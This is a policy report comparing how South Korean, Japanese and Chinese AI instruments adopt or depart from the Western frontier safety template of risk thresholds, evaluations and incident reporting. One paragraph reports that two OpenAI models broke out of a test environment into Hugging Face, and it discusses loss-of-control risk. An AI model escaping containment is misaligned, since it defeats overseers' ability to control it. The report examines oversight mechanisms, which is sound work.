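# Whether Asian AI laws adopt or depart from the Western frontier safety template

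## The frontier safety template and the three Asian instruments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Since 2024, a common pattern for governing it has taken shape. A developer writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at set levels of risk. The developer then tests its models against those levels, adds safeguards or holds a model back when the results warrant it, and tells the public or a regulator what it did. Companies accepted a first version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The European Union published a longer version in July 2025, in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code). The features that recur in these texts make up the frontier safety template.

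Over the same period, South Korea wrote the AI Basic Act, Japan the AI Promotion Act, and China the AI Safety Governance Framework. Whether these instruments reproduce the template or follow other designs matters in practice. A developer that releases one model in many countries can comply with one set of requirements more cheaply than with several, and regulators who use the same categories can compare their findings. But mistakes in a shared design spread to every country that adopts it.

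The template already has some influence in industry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government counted sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East, and South Korean firms also signed. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

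AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs and applies to highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the set of covered models changes as the technology advances. Each company committed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

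The core of the text is a company's promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep its risks below thresholds the company has set. A threshold is the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A company might place one at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it has to be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The company assesses its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It explains which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds, and it continues only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them.

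Companies also promised to be open with the public about all of this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The signatories choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The text does not list the severe risks it covers, and it provides for no inspector or penalty. A company may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text also does not require anyone to report accidents. The closest provision is a promise to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model rather than harm it has already done.

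### How the EU Code fits into the AI Act

The EU Code is based on a statute, the AI Act of 2024. Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act states these binding duties briefly, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter details one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

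The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. A provider that does not sign must satisfy the same articles by other means. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, which had joined at Seoul, is not on the list. The Code's opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

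*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments. A provider first writes a framework, which it must confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The framework contains the provider's risk tiers (the Code's word for thresholds), the safeguards that each tier requires, and an estimate of when the provider will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

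Next comes the assessment. Every signatory has to examine four risks by name:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

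A provider must set tiers for the four named risks. It has to define them by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is still a tier left to trigger a response. The provider then compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, since evaluations can underestimate a model and users can get round safeguards. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and start the assessment again.

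The provider should also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. In it, the provider argues that the risk is acceptable, names the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, and supplies its evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

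The chapter ends with incident reporting and record-keeping. Once a provider learns that its model played a part in a serious incident, its deadline for sending a first report depends on the harm. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

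Despite this detail, a provider under the Code still decides for itself which risks are acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments. Unlike at Seoul, it must justify that decision to an authority that can ask questions.

### Which models fall under the European rules

The Act's coverage depends on a model's capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

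Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 10^25 after a million seconds, or about twelve days. Reaching 10^26 would take the same chips nearly four months.

This compute threshold determines whether a model comes under the rules, while the risk thresholds in a safety framework determine what a developer must do once testing shows a dangerous ability. AI laws often use the word "threshold" for both, and a statute can easily contain one without the other.

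The experts who drafted the safety chapter doubted the 10^25 FLOP threshold from the start. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, while some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute.

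### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its powers: it can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). In serious cases it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

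The European Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has already used the mildest of those powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

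California enacted a version of the template in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, which applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these categories have no direct counterpart in EU law.

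### Seven elements to look for

This section uses the seven-element checklist below to compare Asian laws with the Western approach, because almost any two AI laws look similar when compared only in general terms. The checklist is this report's own, drawn from the Seoul commitments and the European rules, and neither source matches it exactly.

| Element | Seoul commitments | EU Code and AI Act |
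|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP |
| Written safety framework | Yes, public | Yes, in full to the AI Office |
| Evaluation for severe risks | Yes, without a list of risks | Yes, with four named risks |
| Risk thresholds set in advance | Yes, the company chooses them | Yes, the company chooses them and justifies them to the AI Office |
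| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | Mainly to the public | Mainly to the AI Office |
| Serious-incident reporting | No | Yes, with a first report within 2 to 15 days |

The checklist takes the framework, evaluations, thresholds, mitigations and coverage test from both sources, though only the AI Act uses a compute figure to decide coverage. Both sources include disclosure, but to different audiences, so the checklist accepts either. Incident reporting comes only from the European source.

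It is also the element least certain to work in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but if he is right, the EU learned of this one from the same public source as everyone else. At the time, the Commission's enforcement powers were still days or weeks from taking effect.

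The list omits some things that both sources contain. Companies at Seoul promised to assign internal responsibility for safety, and the Code devotes a whole commitment to it. Both also cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Rules on internal responsibility and information security are common well beyond AI, so finding them in an Asian text would be weak evidence that its drafters had followed the template. The thresholds and the rule about not proceeding are far more distinctive. A law that requires risk assessment in general terms, without thresholds or that rule, shares the template's vocabulary but not its mechanism.

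In the EU, Article 55 itself covers evaluation, mitigation and incident reporting, while the written framework, the tiers fixed in advance and the developer's own rule against proceeding appear in the voluntary Code. It is therefore fairer to compare statute with statute and guidance with guidance. Measuring an Asian statute against the Code would treat every missing detail as a departure, even though the EU's own statute lacks some of the same details.

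### The three Asian instruments

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a binding statute. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reports that the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 and that it has applied since January 2026. The Act places duties directly on AI businesses, including the Article 32 safety duties for the most compute-intensive systems. A presidential enforcement decree of January 2026 fills in the details, and the government can amend it without a new statute.

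Japan's AI Promotion Act is also a statute, which parliament passed in May 2025. Its purpose is to promote the development and use of AI. It requires the government to draw up a national plan and calls on businesses to cooperate with public policy, but has no penalties for those that do not. The current plan is the Second AI Basic Plan of July 2026.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a technical document, not a law, that classifies AI risks and recommends countermeasures. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first issued it in September 2024, and the current version is Framework 3.0 of September 2026. It is not binding by itself, and China's binding rules on AI are in other texts. Despite its name, it also differs from the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, because a state committee wrote it for a whole industry, while each Seoul framework is one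 developer's account of its own models.

This comparison therefore covers a binding statute with duties, a promotion statute without penalties and a non-binding technical document. An element may be missing from one of them because the government rejected it or because that kind of document would never contain it. For instance, a standards committee cannot fine anyone, so the lack of fines in its document is not evidence about Chinese policy. An element that does appear carries much more weight in a Korean article that the state can enforce than in a Chinese recommendation.

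### What lock-in means

Lock-in occurs when an early design persists because it has become hard to change, even if people know of a better one. This can happen in several ways, for example when companies organise their staff and testing around a rule, or when other countries copy it into statutes that only a parliament can amend. A rule can also persist without being locked in. The EU's 10^25 figure has survived criticism so far, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, so its survival may reflect delay more than lock-in. Wide adoption doesn't establish lock-in either, since many countries can share a rule and still revise it easily.

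## Three answers: adoption, departure, or shared form with different force

There are three competing views of the Asian instruments. On the adoption view, Asian governments are taking up the frontier safety template. On the departure view, they are keeping their own designs, even where they use the same words as Europe. On the more recent shared-form view, countries increasingly cover the same safety functions in the same terms, but few require anyone to perform them. Few supporters of any view have written about South Korea, Japan and China together, so each view combines claims about single countries with claims about the world as a whole.

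### Adoption

The writers closest to this view describe convergence rather than adoption. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, makes the fullest case. It argues that the major powers, though rivals in chips and trade, are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. Four dangers recur in their policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. These are close to the four risks the EU Code names.

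The article also finds agreement on three tools. Governments identify the most advanced models partly by training compute, while developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents quickly. The article places the compute thresholds in both South Korea's law and China's TC260 framework near 10^26 FLOP. As evidence on testing, it cites the EU AI Act, a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI, another from the Emirati company G42, and an American executive order of June 2026. The order creates a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

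The list includes both a Korean statute, which binds companies, and frameworks that laboratories can rewrite at will, so it shows common concerns better than common obligations. It also omits the rule that a developer must withhold a model when safeguards are inadequate.

Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at South Korea's science ministry, made a similar claim about his country's law. Kim told reporters that the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", but did not say which texts that consensus came from. Officials also called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, which is doubtful because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025. Jie contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with a European focus on sensitive uses such as recruitment, but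 omits the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

For China, the adoption view relies mainly on the dangers that official documents now name. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, the predecessor of the current one, added warnings that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also added an appendix that puts human control of AI systems first among its principles. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the attention to extreme risks among the version's most important changes. Hong was observing that such risks had entered Chinese policy, and did not claim that China had taken them from a Western text.

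Cyrus Hodes, who founded the organisation AI Safety Connect, describes how common rules could develop without a treaty. In his account, which Schwab and colleagues report under the name "convergence through practice", voluntary commitments become shared assessment methods, then similar standards, and finally market expectations that work like regulation.

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. It will probably borrow a test that other developers and government institutes already trust. Standards bodies then put that test into a written standard. Once banks and ministries ask for the results before they buy, a developer that skips the test loses sales, even in a country with no AI safety law. Buyers matter a great deal in this account because if several large economies ask the same things of the systems entering their markets,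 developers have a reason to comply wherever they are based.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from Alibaba and CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, alongside Hodes and members of Western safety groups such as FAR.AI and GovAI. Its contributors probably share a vocabulary and perhaps some methods, but their participation does not commit their governments to anything.

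Hodes is not certain that the process will last, and asks in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* (2026) whether geopolitical rivalry is weakening the new institutions before they are established. Chatham House is more pessimistic, and thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation. Both could be right, but companies and standards bodies can agree on common tests without much of the cooperation between governments that Chatham House is writing about.

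### Departure

Japan is the clearest case for this view, partly because its preference for voluntary rules predates the template. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, a paper on Japan's 2023 G7 presidency from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier report in which the economy ministry considered binding AI rules across all sectors unnecessary for now, because technology would change faster than the rules could. The ministry preferred "agile governance", in which officials issue non-binding guidance and keep revising it with companies and other interested groups.

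Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University and a former official of that ministry, sets out the current version of the argument in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025). Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, a company can break the law by failing to follow a required process. Japan recommends such processes rather than requiring them, and its authorities act under existing laws if harm results. Habuka wants countries to aim for interoperability, meaning companies and regulators can work across different rules without first making them identical.

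This is a real alternative to the template, but it suits some risks better than others. If a hiring tool discriminates, a court can award the applicants compensation afterwards. The template addresses harms that may be too large to compensate, so it places the developer's decision before release.

Habuka attributes part of the difference to culture, saying that Europeans see AI strictly as a tool while the Japanese more readily accept a relationship with it as equals. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, likewise connects Japan's soft law and its interest in interoperability to the country's culture and society. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese policy has changed faster than culture does. In February 2025 a government study group proposed an approach very different from that of two official reports of early 2024, according to CSIS's *New Government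 Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. The paper describes Japan as slowing its move towards regulation at the same time as its American and European allies. So Japan chose the light touch in a particular political climate, and could later choose a different approach.

China also departs from the template in how it governs AI. Sheehan and Singer, who supply much of the evidence for the adoption view, report that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state's main internet and AI regulator, guided the framework's drafting, and that officials can turn its contents into technical standards and rules for particular sectors. They judge that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, and that it shows other countries a "Chinese approach" without preparing any specific international agreement. They add that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's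 binding AI rules so far. On this reading, the state has added the risks of loss of control and weapons misuse to a system it built for other purposes.

Some supporters of the departure view point to diplomacy. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes two rival groupings: Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded with 29 countries in Shanghai in July 2026. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as lasting. But rival groupings can have similar safety rules, because a coalition for securing chips doesn't affect whether a developer in Shanghai tests whether its model can help with weapons.

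### Leicht's argument about countries without frontier developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a more general reason why a country might do better to depart from the template. He writes about the "middle powers", advanced economies other than the United States and China, which build no frontier models themselves.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Leicht argues against the idea that middle powers can influence how foreign companies build AI by setting conditions for market access. According to that idea, a company that wants to sell in a large market but cannot afford to build a separate model for it has to change the model it builds for everyone.

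Leicht accepts that this has worked before, but he thinks the conditions that allowed it no longer hold. Such laws last when mid-level officials settle them before politicians and voters take much notice. Companies then build compliance routines around the rules, which makes them hard to remove by the time opposition forms. AI now has the attention of governments everywhere, and Washington watches what foreign regulators ask of American companies. If a rule became burdensome, the developer could ask the US administration to resist it. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU Code a "very effective implementation tool", yet he expects little enforcement once it begins to burden developers. The AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 don't show whether he is right, because answering questions is much easier for a developer than withdrawing a model.

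Leicht also argues that a middle power that uses up its limited influence in Washington on frontier rules makes that sacrifice alone, while the whole world shares any benefit. He recommends that it instead strengthen its defences against criminals who use AI, protect its economy from disruption and plan how to use the technology well.

*Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Leicht, 2026) argues that a country with no frontier developer "to tax and regulate" can suffer most of the harm from AI and miss most of the gain. Foreign criminals and competitors can use a model against it even if nobody at home does. But the benefits depend on access, and in spring 2026 a handful of American firms had the most capable model about two months before anyone else. A middle power therefore needs access to frontier AI, an economy that uses it well, and a strategic position that protects both. *The Race Worth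 Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly says that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race in which middle powers can compete.

Leicht is giving advice, mostly to AI safety advocates, and does not assess the Korean, Japanese or Chinese instruments. His argument fits Japan's priorities well. It cannot explain China, which has frontier developers to regulate, and South Korea has put duties on model builders into a statute, which is roughly what he advises against. The argument could also stop applying to middle powers. In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he favours a joint effort by these countries to build their own frontier models, which would give them developers to regulate if it succeeded.

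### Shared form, different force

Schwab and colleagues state the third view, that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Their survey of twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea and Japan, found that most address the same functions, such as assessing large-scale risks and evaluating models, and describe them in similar terms. Few impose a binding duty on the company that builds the model. Most existing obligations fall on those who deploy or buy AI, on online platforms, or on firms that regulators already supervise, such as banks.

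This finding partly agrees with each of the other views. The shared subjects are what the adoption view predicts. The focus on deployment is close to what Leicht recommends, and Schwab and colleagues remark that these jurisdictions have already largely made the shift he proposes. They read the pattern as a distinct design rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. South Korea is their exception in Asia. In the survey, only South Korea and the EU have passed binding laws that link a definition and a compute threshold to assessment and evaluation duties. Schwab and colleagues consider South Korea's approach as far from Japan's voluntary tools as either is from the EU's approach.

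Habuka's comparison supports the same view, although he values Japan's separate path. He finds that Japan's guidelines for business largely include the risk management, documentation and transparency that the EU requires for high-risk AI, but without the legal obligation. Because he is comparing rules for sensitive uses of AI, the overlap does not establish that Japanese guidance contains anything like the frontier template's risk thresholds.

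Whether the lack of legal force matters is also disputed. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, defends "functional equivalence", the principle that regulators should ask whether another country's mechanism gives equivalent protection, even if it looks different. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* reports a related argument that linked instruments can keep the system coherent without convergence. For example, the Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework can connect to the EU AI Act's transparency duties. On these arguments, a voluntary report in Japan might give protection equivalent to a compulsory one in the EU, but only if companies actually write the report and include what a regulator would need.

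Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so they did not survey China. Applying their conclusion to China is a risky guess, because Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese guidance to become binding standards unusually fast.

### Where the three views disagree

The views imply different predictions on five points. Their supporters did not propose these tests, but the predictions follow from their arguments.

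| Point in dispute | Adoption | Departure | Shared form, different force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the legal duties match? | Yes, increasingly | No, the laws address other actors or stages | The subjects match, the binding duties mostly do not |
| Do the duties reach an actual model? | Yes, now or as models grow | They mainly reach uses of AI | Rarely |
| Do developers behave alike anyway? | Yes, and practice leads the law | Only where their own governments and customers want the same things | Legal texts alone cannot tell |
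| Does the resemblance come from copying? | Partly, though common dangers may also explain it | Very little | The vocabulary comes from a few international texts |
| Would it be hard to undo? | Yes, once standards and buyers depend on it | No, governments can revise their own designs | Words are easy to change, separate compliance systems less so |

The same fact about legal duties can support opposite conclusions. South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. GCSP's article counts this as evidence of consensus, because governments in several countries use compute to identify the most advanced models. Schwab and colleagues count it as a divergence, because a model between the two thresholds has special duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Checking only whether a law has a compute threshold therefore favours the conclusion that Asian laws adopt the Western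 template.

A duty can also match the Western template in its text but apply to no one. In January 2026 the South Korean government believed that no existing model, at home or abroad, met its criteria, according to Jie. Supporters of the adoption view can reply that the government wrote the rule for future models, which is reasonable while training compute keeps rising. That reply gets weaker if capabilities advance for years and still no model meets the criteria.

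Developers' conduct could test Hodes's argument against the legal one. Schwab and colleagues warn that an instrument's legal form is a poor guide to the behaviour it produces, and cite Japan as a country where there can be pressure without binding law. If companies in Tokyo and Hangzhou publish risk thresholds and withhold models that exceed them, practice has converged even though the statutes have not. Publishing frameworks while still releasing every model on schedule would show convergence only in the documents.

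Copying is harder to establish than resemblance. GCSP's article describes the pieces as emerging "independently" in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. If so, "adoption" is the wrong word, even for rules that end up nearly identical. Two governments that fear biological weapons may both decide to test for them without reading each other's laws. They are much less likely to arrive separately at the same arbitrary detail, so a shared number or odd phrase is better evidence of borrowing than a shared concern. The direction of influence is also uncertain. South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, and Japan led the G7 when it began the Hiroshima AI Process, so both governments helped write the international texts they might now appear to copy.

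The last disagreement is about what would become hard to change. On Hodes's account, common practice would become hard to change once tests, standards and purchasing rules all assume it. Leicht's account of market leverage implies that later laws become less entrenched than the first ones did, because opponents now organise sooner. Schwab and colleagues report that where official guidance is vague, companies build temporary compliance systems around their own interpretation, and that these systems become entrenched country by country until they are expensive to merge. Differences between countries would then persist even if every government came to prefer the same template.

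## Does South Korea's AI Basic Act impose the template's duties?

South Korea's Act imposes roughly half of the template. The operator of a covered system must assess and reduce the system's risks, prepare for accidents and report to a minister, but does not have to set risk thresholds in advance or promise to withhold a model that crosses one. When these duties took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met the criteria for coverage.

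Most of the Act is about building an AI industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's article list (KLRI, 2026) shows seventeen articles that support AI development through measures such as data policy, start-up support and research institutes. Six articles, 31 to 36, set rules for businesses. Article 32 contains the safety duties for what English summaries call high-performance AI, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* treats it as a separate regulatory track.

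The rules under Article 32 have four layers. The statute states the duties, and the presidential enforcement decree determines which systems they apply to. A ministerial safety notice will explain how operators must carry out the duties, and it will bind them once the Ministry of Science and ICT finalises it. The fourth layer is non-binding guidelines. In November 2025 the ministry was collecting comments on drafts of the decree, two notices and five guidelines (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). The decree became final in January 2026, but the safety notice was still a draft in late August.

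Much of what follows about that draft comes from the objections that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent the ministry on 24 August 2026 (BSA, 2026). BSA wants the notice postponed and rewritten, but it quotes the draft's definitions and deadlines directly.

High-impact AI is a separate category, based on what people use a system for. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and school assessment. According to the law firm Cooley, operators in these fields must explain the system's results, protect users, keep a human in charge and document what they did. A model that screens job applicants can be high-impact even if it is far too small for Article 32 to apply.

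### Three conditions, all of them necessary

A system comes under Article 32 only if it meets all three conditions in the decree, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, set out in November:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

Only the first condition is numerical. The second presumably changes as the technology advances, so a model could meet it at release and fail it three years later. The third resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which also concerns life, safety and fundamental rights, but the third condition also requires the effects to be broad.

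In the EU, the compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below it. In South Korea, exceeding the country's compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient for Article 32 to apply. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the article even if tests show that it can help a novice build a biological weapon. A model above the threshold can also be excluded because it poses too little risk or is too old.

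Summaries often imply that exceeding the compute threshold is enough for a model to be covered. Cooley, working from the draft decree, gives only the compute figure. BSA lists all three conditions but later writes as if every model above 10^26 FLOP were covered. Some English accounts also give the figure as operations per second, which would be absurd because a developer would need 100 billion chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, to reach it. Others put the EU threshold at 10^26 FLOP too, ten times its actual value of 10^25.

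South Korea's threshold has not changed since the government first proposed it. Digital Policy Alert recorded the figure in the September 2025 draft decree, Asia Business Daily reported the same figure from the November draft, and BSA gave it as the current threshold in August 2026.

### A worked example

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

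training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only some of the total.

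Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the Korean one. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds, but its developer would still have to check the other two Korean conditions.

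The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, but according to BSA, the draft notice counts "any training-related computation", including data pre-processing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Operators may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to the model's abilities, which would presumably exclude abandoned experiments. BSA complains that the draft does not define a substantial contribution. What counts could determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. If the larger model above had trained on 32 trillion tokens, its main run would use 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. A further 5 × 10^24 FLOP of later training would take it over.

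The draft also covers companies that did not build the original model. An operator that turns an uncovered system into a covered one through a "substantial modification" takes on every duty in Article 32. BSA objects that such a company would have to assess risks from the original development without access to the training data or test results, while the original developer would have no duties.

That would be a bad allocation of duties, but ordinary fine-tuning should seldom cause it. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the gap between 9.6 × 10^25 and the threshold. Only a company that trains on a scale close to the original developer's, or starts from a model already very near the threshold, would push a system over it. For those few cases, BSA proposes limiting the modifier's duties to the risks it introduced.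 This seems sensible, but it would leave a gap unless someone were also responsible for the original model.

### Whether any model meets the test

In January 2026, the government believed that no model at home or abroad met all three conditions. That is still the best official answer, but it does not show whether every model fell short on compute or whether some failed the technology or risk condition.

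The answer may soon change. With 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, a developer would reach 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. The leading American developers are the most likely to have crossed the compute threshold by now, but this is an inference from the scale of their computing, not an official finding. 김's article of November 2026 explains the test without naming a model that meets it. BSA does not name one either, though its members include companies that would be among the first affected.

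A Korean developer could build a competitive model at the scale of the first example and remain well below the threshold. If Article 32 begins to apply to anyone, it will probably apply first to foreign companies, which makes the rules on foreign operators more important than they look.

### What a covered operator has to do

Article 32 first requires an operator to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, from development through use. A single test before release would not satisfy this duty. In this respect, Article 32 is close to the Seoul commitments.

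The operator must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must submit the results of all these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT, but Article 32 does not require it to publish them. Researchers and customers may therefore learn less about a covered model from the disclosures Korean law requires than from the framework its developer has already published voluntarily.

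The duties leave open much of what a risk assessment must cover. The draft notice defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. BSA points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property. The definition therefore covers discrimination and leaks of personal data as well as a weapons attack or a large cyberattack. But it does not single out the four dangers that every signatory of the EU Code has to examine, so an operator could assess privacy at length and loss of control only briefly.

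The gap is larger at the next step, mitigation. Article 32 requires an operator to mitigate the risks it has assessed, but not to decide beforehand how much risk would be too much. Under the template, a developer might commit in advance to withhold a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A developer that finds the same ability under Article 32 can add a filter, report the filter to the minister and release the model. The filter counts as mitigation, but the article provides no measure of whether it is enough.

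South Korea also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, before parliament passed the Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The Act now gives the institute a statutory basis. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the institute's task as AI safety research and suggests it may help develop specific standards for human oversight. Technical standards could later supply some of the missing measures, but a research task doesn't give the institute the power to stop a release.

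### Incident reports in the draft notice

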